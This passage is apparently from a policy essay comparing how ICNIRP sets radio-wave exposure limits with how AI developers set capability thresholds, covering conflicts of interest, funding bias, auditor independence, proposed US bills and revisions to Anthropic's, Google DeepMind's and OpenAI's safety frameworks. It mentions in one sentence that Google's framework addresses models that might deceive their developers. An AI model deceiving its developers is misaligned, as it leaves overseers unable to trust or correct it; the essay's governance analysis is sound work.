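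A company is also less likely to abandon a rule that starts with cheap measures. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, a $500 million delay is worthwhile only if its chance of preventing that loss is above 1 in 2,000. For a $5 million monitoring system, the chance only has to be above 1 in 200,000. Developers could therefore add monitoring and tighten security on weak evidence, and keep long delays for cases where test results begin to resemble Astra's in August.

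## Industry influence on the people who set limits

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for a limit is good enough. ICNIRP's members judge which effects are substantiated, and OpenAI's staff judged when they could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous. If the people making these judgments depend on the industry that a limit would restrict, they may set it too loosely, even if they are honest.

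Economists call this capture, which means that an industry comes to shape the decisions of the body that should constrain it. It can happen in at least four ways:

- The industry pays the standard-setter, or pays for the research that the standard-setter relies on.
- The same people work for both, at once or in turn.
- The standard-setter recruits experts who already agree with one another, so nobody argues for a different limit.
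- Only the industry holds the data, so the standard-setter sees what companies choose to show it.

A closed circle of experts can form without help from industry. It becomes useful to industry when its members share the view that the product is safe.

### ICNIRP's rules on independence

ICNIRP's rules are strictest about money and jobs. It does not admit anyone who works for industry, or for another organisation that could gain financially from its advice (ICNIRP, 2022). Paid consultants to such organisations can't contribute either, except in rare cases, such as when the payment is very small, and ICNIRP publishes its reasons for any exception. Each year, members must declare their jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and any research money from companies, along with the relevant interests of people close to them. ICNIRP publishes the declarations online with its assessment of each.

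ICNIRP takes no money from industry. *Funding & Governance* lists the German environment ministry, the European Union, the International Radiation Protection Association and the Norwegian and Australian radiation agencies among ICNIRP's funders. ICNIRP does not pay its members, who are mostly employed by universities and radiation protection agencies, some of which let them do ICNIRP work during office hours. ICNIRP also publishes its draft guidelines for comment, so companies and campaigners can both criticize them publicly.

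The rules do less to stop members from bringing in people who think like them. Current members can propose new ones, as can radiation protection bodies. According to ICNIRP's *Declaration of Personal Interests*, if a member's job might compromise the Commission's independence, its members decide by simple majority whether that person can stay. ICNIRP looks for a balance of expertise when it appoints members, and considers gender and geography, but it doesn't mention a balance of opinion on whether weak radio waves do harm.

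### The same names on several committees

Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist who has long argued that mobile phones cause brain tumours, is one of ICNIRP's most persistent critics. In *Health risks from radiofrequency radiation, including 5G, should be assessed by experts* (2020), Hardell and Carlberg object that the same few scientists sit on many of the committees that advise governments about radio waves.

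*Self-referencing authorships behind the ICNIRP 2020 radiation protection guidelines* (Nordhagen and Flydal, 2022) provides the fullest evidence for this. ICNIRP based the health assessment in its guidelines largely on reviews by other bodies, and called the WHO's draft review "independent". But five of the six people in the core group behind that draft belonged to ICNIRP or its group of expert advisers, and three of the five also helped write the guidelines. Nordhagen and Flydal also found at least one person who helped write the guidelines on each of the other review committees. Eric van Rongen, who chaired ICNIRP until 2020, was scientific secretary of the Dutch committee whose reports the guidelines cite on cancer.

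The committees shared some members. This is serious because a reader of the guidelines would think that several separate committees had looked at the evidence and agreed.

Microwave News' *The Lies Must Stop Disband ICNIRP* (2020) describes an omission by a nine-person panel that reports each year to the Swedish radiation authority. Van Rongen and another ICNIRP member, Martin Röösli, sat on the panel. Its report on April to December 2018 left out the final results of the NTP's rat study, which came out that November. Both men replied that the previous year's report had covered the study. But that report discussed a draft, in which the NTP rated the evidence of cancer as "some". In the final version, the NTP raised its rating for the heart tumours to "clear".

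Nordhagen and Flydal also counted the guidelines' 158 references. They set aside 52 on technical matters such as how the body regulates its temperature. Of the rest, 91 came from a network of co-authors linked to ICNIRP, and only 15 were papers on radio waves and health from outside that network. They found that the smallest group with at least one member involved in every paper, review and ICNIRP publication from the network had 17 people.

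The figure of 17 is less damning than it sounds. The network includes 78 research papers, so 17 people could cover them all with about five each, and senior scientists in a small field often co-author many more than that. Judging whether 17 is unusually few would require the same count for a document on the other side, such as the 2022 paper by Belyaev and colleagues. The network is also broad, since current or former ICNIRP members and advisers co-authored 57 of the papers and the other 21 count because of less direct links.

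Four of the 15 outside papers supported ICNIRP's position, and Nordhagen and Flydal discount all four. They point out that two of the papers each had a co-author who had published with ICNIRP members elsewhere. They accept that the third is independent but consider its method discredited. The fourth called the evidence on genetic damage inconsistent, and they say ICNIRP misreported it by citing it for "no substantiated evidence" of effects that matter for health. This last complaint, about accuracy, may be fair. But if publishing with an ICNIRP member makes a scientist less independent, few experienced scientists who agree with ICNIRP could count as outsiders in a field this small.

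### Calls to replace ICNIRP

In June 2020, two members of the European Parliament, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, published a report subtitled "Conflicts of Interest, Corporate Capture and the Push for 5G". They profiled ICNIRP's members, listed research money some had received from phone companies, and objected to ICNIRP's ties with the IEEE committee, in which industry engineers take part. According to Microwave News, they concluded that ICNIRP should be disbanded and replaced with a "new, public and fully independent" panel.

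Nordhagen and Flydal call this an EU report, which overstates its authority. Two politicians produced it, and the European Commission had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier. *5G Deployments and the Protection of Public Health* (2020) says the Commission was not aware of any conflicts of interest among ICNIRP's members. It cites a decision by the EU's ombudsman as support, but the complaint in that case was about one of the EU's own scientific committees.

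Past research funding from industry is the hardest part of the charge to assess. ICNIRP requires members to declare such funding but doesn't automatically exclude them for it. Telecommunications companies paid for much of the early research on phones, so a rule against anyone who had ever taken their money would have excluded many of the people who knew the subject best.

In *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025), James Lin, an electrical engineer who served on ICNIRP until 2016, traces the problem back further. He argues that the American military steered early research towards heating and that an "industry-regulatory complex" now defends the result. He points out that in 2006 the IEEE replaced its limit of 1.6 W/kg over 1 gram of tissue with ICNIRP's looser 2 W/kg over 10 grams, apparently to make the two standards match. Matching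 standards save manufacturers money, but regulators have their own reasons to want them, so the change doesn't show who was behind it.

### Whether the funder affects the result

A committee that takes no industry money still reads industry-funded research. In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) examined 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to signals like those from a phone. They checked whether each paper reported at least one statistically significant effect, such as one on brain activity or reaction times.

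| Who paid | Experiments | Reported at least one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Industry and others | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Not stated | 22 | 17 (77%) |

Among the industry-funded experiments, 4 reported an effect and 8 did not, compared with 9 and 2 among the publicly funded ones. The odds ratio is (4 ÷ 8) ÷ (9 ÷ 2) = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.78. Adjusting for the size, design or quality of the experiments made little difference.

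The industry-funded papers also measured more outcomes, with a median of 17.5 against 10 in the publicly funded ones. If phones had no effect and each outcome had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a study with 17.5 outcomes would report at least one effect about 59% of the time (1 − 0.95^17.5). Only 33% of the industry-funded papers did. Some researchers may have left out inconvenient results, or they may have corrected for the number of tests, which is good statistical practice. Outcomes within one experiment also tend to rise and fall together, which makes at least one false alarm less likely than the formula implies.

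Huss and colleagues say they can't tell whose results were closer to the truth. Publicly funded researchers may have wanted to find an effect. The experiments with mixed funding were the best designed. In 8 of the 14, neither the volunteers nor the people assessing them knew when the signal was on, compared with 3 of the 11 publicly funded experiments and 1 of the 12 that industry paid for alone.

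Later research found the same pattern, but weaker. Van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer experiments, this time relying on abstracts. The odds ratio for industry funding in the new group was 0.33, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 3.06, so there may have been no difference. For both groups together it was 0.55, or 0.20 after adjusting for year of publication. The adjustment matters because many industry-funded experiments were early, and early experiments found effects more often regardless of who funded them. The share reporting an effect fell from 63% in the first review to 36% in the second. Van Nierop and colleagues suggest that better equipment may have removed clues, such as warmth or a faint noise, that told volunteers when the phone was on.

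Experiments on cells show a similar pattern. Vijayalaxmi and Prihoda (2019), in *Funding Source, Quality of Publications and Outcome in Genetic Damage*, reviewed 225 papers and found that 80% of the industry-funded ones reported no difference between exposed and unexposed cells, compared with 49% of the government-funded ones. But the industry-funded experiments were also better controlled, and better experiments tend to report DNA damage less often. In *A scoping review and evidence map of radiofrequency field exposure and genotoxicity*, 59% of all studies reported damage, compared with 48% of the higher-quality experiments. Differences in quality may therefore explain some of the gap between funders.

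Companies can pay for research without controlling it. In two of the newer experiments that van Nierop and colleagues reviewed, a university separated the researchers from their industry sponsor, and the researchers in both reported effects. Interphone, a large international study of phones and brain tumours, had a similar arrangement. According to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, two industry associations gave money to the International Union against Cancer, which passed it on under published agreements that guaranteed the scientists' independence. Such an arrangement costs little to set up, though two experiments are far too few to prove that it works.

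Anke Huss and Martin Röösli, who worked on both reviews of funding, later became members of ICNIRP. A body that wanted to hide industry influence would probably not have chosen them.

### ICNIRP's replies and its critics' own interests

ICNIRP seldom answers its critics in detail, but it made an exception for Frank (2021), a public health journal essay that called for precaution over 5G and accused ICNIRP's members of conflicts of interest. ICNIRP's *Misconceptions clarification* (2021) calls the accusations false and unsupported. ICNIRP used the 400 words the journal allowed it entirely on conflicts of interest, and posted a longer reply on its website. In 2022 it published a statement of its rules, partly to correct misinformation about how it works.

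In *Response to the letter from members of the ICBE-EMF*, Karipidis and colleagues defend their cancer review for the WHO and write that none of them has any link to the telecommunications industry. Röösli, a co-author, declares in the same letter that he was an unpaid board member of a Swiss research foundation from 2011 to 2018. *Cognitive Performance Measures in Bioelectromagnetic Research* lists Nokia Siemens Networks, Orange and Swisscom among what appear to be that foundation's sponsors. Röösli says that industry has no seat on the foundation's scientific board. The tie is weak and he disclosed it, but Karipidis and colleagues did not need to claim that they had no links at all.

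Karipidis and colleagues also accuse several of their critics of hiding interests of their own. They cite *The population health effects from 5G* (de Vocht and Albers, 2022), which examined 15 reviews and commentaries on 5G and health from the first three years of the debate. Seven had authors with links to campaign groups, an eighth was borderline, and only two had links to industry. Most of the campaign-linked authors called for a moratorium or other restrictions, none formally assessed the quality of the studies they cited, and few declared their links. Hardell co-wrote three of the papers and declared no conflict in any of them. De Vocht and Albers report that he had taken money from industry and pressure groups, and had testified for plaintiffs in hearings about phones and brain tumours.

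De Vocht and Albers call the problem "white hat bias", meaning distortion in the service of a good cause. Weller and McCredden disagree in *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*, arguing that scientists who join advocacy groups are meeting an ethical obligation and have no conflict to declare. In a commentary on that paper, De Vocht and Albers (2024) answer that the journal's own rules count non-financial interests as conflicts. They are right. Someone who has publicly demanded a moratorium would find it embarrassing to conclude that 5G is harmless, just as a member of ICNIRP would find it embarrassing to conclude that the guidelines are unsafe.

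The two sides agree more than they seem to notice about disclosing ICNIRP membership. De Vocht and Albers think Karipidis should have declared his in two papers on 5G. Nordhagen and Flydal quote a 2008 opinion from the ethics board of Sweden's Karolinska Institute that membership may be a conflict of interest and should be stated. De Vocht has since filed a declaration of interests with ICNIRP, on the form it uses for members, advisers and nominees. That doesn't undermine his analysis of the 15 papers, which anyone can repeat.

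### Telling capture from honest agreement

Experts who have studied a question properly may agree because the evidence is clear, or because somebody selected them for their shared opinion. *Call for consensus debate on mobile phone radiation and health* observes that ICNIRP, the IEEE committee and their rivals, including ICBE-EMF, each choose scientists who already agree, so they reach a consensus easily.

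Most of the evidence against ICNIRP is of a kind that would turn up either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that industry has captured a committee, then learns that its members mostly cite one another. If 95% of captured committees do this, and so do 80% of honest ones in small fields, the chance of capture rises to only

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

A better test would look for behaviour that is rare among honest experts. Researchers could give committee members the methods of an experiment, tell half of them that it found harm and half that it found none, and ask them to rate its quality. Suppose 60% of captured committees would mark the experiment down for finding harm, but only 10% of honest ones would. If a committee did so, the estimated probability that it was captured would rise from 20% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one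 such test could be stronger evidence than a long list of shared memberships. Huss and colleagues took a step in this direction by having two colleagues reassess the abstracts and titles without knowing who had paid for the studies.

Blind ratings would reveal bias but not its source. To attribute the bias to industry, an investigator would also need to show that it is associated with industry funding, for example that members with past industry grants are more lenient than members without them.

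When ICNIRP's experts had some freedom, their decisions did not consistently favor industry. In 2020, ICNIRP kept its whole-body safety factors, although it could have used the fall in uncertainty to justify loosening them. It also kept reference levels that can let small children exceed the basic restriction, which saved operators from a stricter rule. This mixed record looks more like the work of scientists with a settled opinion than of a group that does what industry wants.

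There is therefore fairly good evidence of a closed circle, but only weak evidence that industry controls it. The circle also includes government agencies. ARPANSA, which rejects the WHO's animal cancer review, helps to fund ICNIRP and employs Karipidis. BfS, which criticises the same review, employs a member of ICNIRP's secretariat. The agencies' arguments may still be correct, but neither agency's agreement with ICNIRP should be counted as fully independent support.

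### AI companies as judges of their own models

Critics who say industry influences radiation limits have to argue that it reaches the standard-setter indirectly. In AI, the company that would lose money under a strict threshold writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. The main safeguards against bias are outsiders to whom the company itself grants access.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. The reviewers should know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest and see the report with few or no redactions. METR's review of the August report let outsiders see how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated research. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers, doesn't have to accept their conclusions and decides how much of the evidence the public may see.

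METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. By ICNIRP's standards, its funding looks reasonably independent. Shared personnel are harder to avoid. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such overlap is a problem even without any misconduct, because few people understand the most capable models well, and many of those people have worked with one another. If they share a blind spot, having another organisation review a report won't reveal it.

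The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a different kind of check because it works through the company's ownership. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees own no shares but gain the power to choose a majority of the board, so they could remove directors who ignored safety. They have a narrower direct say over individual models, covering decisions that rely heavily on what rivals would do. They also depend on the company for much of their information, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without their consent.

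The Frontier Model Forum is much less independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members are companies that develop frontier models. Their employees would not be eligible to serve on ICNIRP. The forum and its reports can help members agree on terms and share test methods, as engineers do on the IEEE committee.

### Auditors that the companies hire

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

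Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can replace them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

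AI companies could adopt the same design without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let somebody else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a test of a model is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because the result depends on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities. But the second team would only need to find cases where the first missed something large.

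### Three bills in Congress

A federal regulator could take the final decision away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how much power they would give the regulator.

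| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

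The MONITOR Act would do the most to change who decides whether a model is released. A company could not release its model without the regulator's approval, even if it was sure its own threshold was sensible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could block a dangerous model but would have no binding federal standard to cite, so it might end up arguing about the company's own definitions.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the problem of data, since evaluators inside a company can see results that it would never publish. But they would also work alongside the people they evaluate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, has traditionally limited them to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the operator. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner, because the companies could offer them jobs at several times a government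 salary. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If models improved ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, they would improve 27-fold in that time (9^1.5).

Which department sets AI limits could matter as much as the powers it has. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained that it neglected safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. Separation frees officials from having to weigh safety against their own department's other goals, though it doesn't protect them from politicians, who have recently pressed the nuclear regulator to reconsider its radiation limits.

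### Which of ICNIRP's rules could carry over

Two of ICNIRP's rules would be easy to copy now. Everyone who writes, reviews or approves a capability threshold could publish a yearly declaration of interests, and companies could publish draft thresholds for comment before adopting them. AI declarations should ask especially about shares, since a former employee may still own stock worth more than years of salary. They should also cover campaign groups and public commitments, since ICNIRP's critics and defenders have both been faulted over these. Declarations are useful only if somebody acts on them. IARC removed scientists from its 2011 working group on radio waves because of conflicts of interest, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*.

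A panel that sets AI thresholds could bar industry employees from voting, but it could not exclude all of them from advising. ICNIRP can manage without industry scientists because a university can buy a phone, build an exposure chamber and do the research itself. Universities cannot train frontier models, and most people who know how a new one behaves work for its developer. The panel could question those people in public and then send them out of the room before it decided. Former employees could vote after they had sold their shares and waited a year or two.

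Members of an AI threshold panel should be paid. ICNIRP revised its 1998 radio-wave guidelines after 22 years, a pace scientists can manage alongside other jobs. An AI panel might have to judge several models a month, and unpaid members would soon rely on the companies' summaries. Paying members with public money would create the fewest conflicts of interest. If governments won't provide it, a levy passed through a third party, as in the Interphone study, would be better than fees from the company under review. The levy could be small. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with sales of $50 billion would pay $5 million a year.

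ICNIRP has no good rule to stop a panel from selecting only like-minded members, so AI standard-setters would have to write their own. They could reserve some seats for qualified people who have publicly disagreed with the majority, and publish dissents alongside decisions. Nominations should come from outside the panel. Deciding who is qualified would be hard, because each side in the dispute over radio-wave safety would call the other unqualified.

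ICNIRP's system provides no example of how to get data from companies. An AI panel would need a legal right to test models before release, with safeguards off and under conditions the panel chose. Without that right, a panel could meet all of ICNIRP's independence rules and still know only what companies chose to tell it.

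## When and how limits are revised

ICNIRP published its main radio-wave guidelines in 1998 and replaced them in 2020. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was on its ninth version by July 2026. Both needed a way to account for new evidence without letting anyone weaken a limit just because it had become inconvenient.

### What ICNIRP changed in 2020

In its comparison of the two versions, ICNIRP says it added rules where the old ones might not be adequate for new technology such as 5G, made others more precise, and removed some that turned out not to protect health.

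| Subject | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-body limit for the public | 0.08 W/kg up to 10 GHz, averaged over 6 minutes | 0.08 W/kg up to 300 GHz, averaged over 30 minutes |
| Averaging area for local exposure at high frequencies | 20 cm² | 4 cm², plus a check over 1 cm² above 30 GHz |
| Local exposures shorter than 6 minutes | A limit on very short pulses to the head | Separate limits above 400 MHz |
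| Pregnant workers | Same limits as other workers | Same limits as the public |
| Sounds that people hear from pulsed radio waves | A limit to prevent them | No limit |

At the highest frequencies, the 2020 limit is stricter than the 1998 limit, although its number is higher. The 1998 guidelines allowed a member of the public to receive 10 W/m², averaged over 20 cm² of skin. A narrow beam could concentrate all of that power on 4 cm², where it would reach 50 W/m². Skin reflects up to half of what hits it, so it would absorb at least 25 W/m². The 2020 limit is 20 W/m² of absorbed power, averaged over 4 cm².

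The old limits also left a gap for short, intense exposures. For the head and torso, 2 W/kg averaged over six minutes allows 2 × 360 = 720 joules per kilogram. A transmitter could in principle deliver all of it in one second, before the heat had time to spread through the tissue. For an exposure of t seconds between 400 MHz and 6 GHz, the 2020 guidelines limit the public to

720 × (0.05 + 0.95 × √(t ÷ 360)) joules per kilogram

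which is about 72 joules per kilogram for one second, a tenth of the earlier allowance. ICNIRP knew of no case in which an exposure within the 1998 limits had caused harm this way. It added the rule because future devices might use such pulses and scientists already understood what they would do to tissue.

Some of the changes allow more exposure. For example, a person may now receive half an hour's whole-body allowance in a single burst. That allowance is 0.08 watts per kilogram for 1,800 seconds, or 144 joules per kilogram. Warming a kilogram of tissue by 1°C takes about 3,500 joules, so the burst would warm the body by about 0.04°C. ICNIRP chose 30 minutes because it better matches the time core temperature takes to rise.

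ICNIRP also stopped limiting the faint clicks or buzzes that people can hear when brief pulses make tissue in the head expand. The tissue warms by about 0.00001°C, and ICNIRP found no evidence that hearing the sound harms anyone. Below 30 MHz, it raised the reference levels because research had shown that stronger fields were needed to reach the basic restriction. It admits that its 2010 revision of some of these levels rested on "relatively weak science" and that the electric-field levels had been very restrictive in practice.

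### Why most of the numbers stayed the same

By 2020, scientists were more certain how much power a body absorbs and how that affects health. ICNIRP writes that this "would justify less conservative reduction factors" for whole-body exposure, but it kept the factors of 10 and 50 because it judged that keeping limits stable would do more good than subtle changes.

Stability has some clear benefits, though ICNIRP doesn't list them. Many countries have copied its limits into law, and manufacturers and laboratories have designed equipment around them. Cutting the public safety factor from 50 to 40 would have raised the limit from 0.08 to 0.1 W/kg. Network operators would have gained a little, but every country would have had to decide whether to follow, and critics would have said the change favored industry.

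The argument for keeping limits stable works best against small changes. If new research showed that people were being hurt at 0.05 W/kg, the cost of reprinting regulations would be a poor reason to keep the limit at 0.08 W/kg. A preference for stability can also protect a limit that was wrong from the start. ICNIRP's record is reassuring here, because in 2020 it tightened several rules without waiting for injuries and declined to loosen the most important one when it could have.

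ICNIRP kept much of its 1998 guidelines because human tissue still responds to heat in the same way. Most of its changes concerned how transmitters deliver power and how engineers should average it. AI developers could similarly separate the amount of harm they are prepared to risk, which should rarely change, from the tests they use to judge a model, which may need to change every few months.

### Tracing a finding to a limit

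In its 2020 guidelines, ICNIRP set out each step from identifying a harm to setting a limit. It says that if research later proves one of its decisions wrong, people can easily identify which limits are affected.

Suppose new experiments showed that absorbing 3 W/kg, rather than 4, could raise core temperature by 1°C. With the same safety factors, the worker limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 W/kg and the public limit from 0.08 to 0.06 W/kg. Above 2 GHz, the whole-body reference level for the public would fall in proportion, from 10 to 7.5 W/m². The limits on local heating would not change.

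If researchers found that limb tissue could be damaged at 40°C rather than 41°C, ICNIRP would allow limbs to warm by 4°C instead of 5°C. Local warming is roughly proportional to absorbed power, so the absorbed-power threshold would fall from 40 to 32 W/kg and the public limit for limbs from 4 to 3.2 W/kg. The whole-body limit would not change.

Publishing the steps lets critics challenge a particular one, and lets everyone work out what would follow if the critics were right. It doesn't settle every argument. ICNIRP acknowledges that it still needs expert judgement to decide, for instance, whether anyone has demonstrated a harm.

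AI thresholds rarely come with enough reasoning for anyone to recalculate them when new evidence appears. When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, it wrote in the policy's changelog that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". That explains the purpose of the change, but a biologist with new evidence about what holds attackers back couldn't use it to calculate how the threshold should change. Even a rough derivation would help, such as a list of the steps an attacker must complete and the evidence about which ones a model makes easier.

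### American limits since 1996

The FCC still uses the phone limit it adopted in 1996, although the IEEE, which wrote it, replaced it in 2006.

In 2013, the FCC opened an inquiry into whether its limits needed reassessing. It closed the inquiry in December 2019 and kept the limits, relying heavily on advice from the FDA that the evidence did not support a change. Campaign groups sued, and in August 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the FCC, two to one.

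The court left the limits in force and did not find them unsafe. It accepted the FCC's explanation about cancer, but found that the agency had not properly responded to evidence it had received of other harms below the limits. The FCC had repeated the FDA's conclusion, which was not enough because the FDA had not explained its reasoning on those harms either. The court told the FCC to justify its method of testing phones and to address children, long-term exposure, newer technology and effects on the environment.

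The FCC took five years to ask for public comments on the issues the court had returned to it. By then, other parts of the government had begun to act. In January 2026, the FDA removed web pages that had reassured the public about phones. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, said the pages contained old conclusions and that it was planning a study. On 17 September, HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the possible health effects of electromagnetic fields.

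The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., used to chair Children's Health Defense, one of the groups that sued the FCC, so outsiders have a reason to look closely at how his department chooses and weighs the evidence it receives. His past role doesn't make the request for evidence improper, since the court had wanted the FCC to gather evidence.

### Scientific and political revision

A revision to a limit is scientific if it responds to new knowledge about the harm, the dose or the measurement, and political if it is made because people with power want a different result. Knowing who ordered a revision is not enough to tell which kind it is, because a politician can ask for a good review and a scientist can write a biased one.

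The FDA removed its conclusions before the new study had produced any. If the old pages were out of date, the agency could have said which statements were wrong and cited the research that had overturned them. ICNIRP did roughly this when it dropped its limit on audible pulses. It named the effect and explained why it no longer counted as harm.

Another useful test is whether officials would have accepted evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion. Leaving a limit alone can be as political as changing it, and the FCC's 2019 decision to keep its limits does badly on this test. If the agency had instead cut them tenfold and justified the cut only by citing another agency's unexplained opinion, phone companies would have sued and probably won.

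Political decisions are still legitimate for some parts of a limit. When Italy raised its limit for occupied buildings in 2024, it was deciding how much precaution was worth the cost, which is a parliament's job. It would not be legitimate for a government that wanted cheaper networks to announce, for that reason, that tissue could tolerate more heat. ICNIRP's method makes such a move easier to spot because it keeps the health threshold separate from the social and economic judgements it leaves to governments.

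AI companies usually use one document both to assess how dangerous an ability is and to set how much danger they will accept. If a company changes a threshold, readers may not be able to tell whether it has learned that the ability is less dangerous or has decided to accept more danger.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Five of the nine versions took effect between late February and early July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes at the end of the policy.

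| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent testing; more flexible tests and safeguards; a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two levels for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
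| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the novel weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed a fully unredacted Risk Report |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to keep a numerical rule. The first version required tests every three months and, as a kind of safety factor, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a capability threshold. After a year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Some tests had also left out basic ways to bring out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

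Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months and dropping the fixed buffer. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving the tests, and that nobody yet knew how to predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are believable, but at twice the normal pace of progress, a model would improve ninefold in six months, which is more than the old buffer.

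The company might have kept a rough buffer and admitted that it was a guess, much as ICNIRP did with its factors of 10 and 50.

### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards. If it couldn't build them in time, it was supposed to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment and divided the safeguards into two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

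Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections against theft that it already had. The RAND Corporation's much higher standard, Security Level 4, is meant to stop most state-backed thieves and now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

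In return, Anthropic began publishing two new kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its own progress toward these goals, which are not binding.

GovAI reports another argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. A threshold with milder consequences might produce more honest assessments, but an honest assessment would then achieve less.

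### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy had an exception for competitors from the beginning, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Before Version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. It now promises modest ones and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or if its competitors strengthen theirs.

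Anthropic's promise to delay a model when it is in the lead lasts only as long as it believes that lead is significant. The company also makes a weaker promise for ordinary competition. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI considers this a valuable addition because it could make companies compete on safety.

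The other two companies had written similar exceptions a year earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers did. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was adjusting them, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

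A careless rival can give an AI company more room, but radio limits work in the opposite direction. Under ICNIRP's guidelines, a person's exposures from different transmitters add up, so if existing masts already use 80% of the limit at some spot, a new operator can use only the remaining 20%.

The companies would reply that one developer's restraint does little good if an attacker can use another company's model. That is true of some dangers, such as help with a known weapon, but less true of an accident inside one company, where the risk comes from that company's own models. A company still benefits from its internal monitoring even if a rival has switched its own off. A competitor clause should therefore specify the threats it covers.

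### How Google and OpenAI revised their frameworks

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2, in February 2025, added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. Version 3, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added the lower, tracked capability levels. Most of these changes widened the framework, but the clause about competitors made all of it less certain.

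OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. In the revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, on the grounds that it could address persuasion through other rules, such as those on political campaigning. It also replaced four risk levels with the two it uses now, High and Critical.

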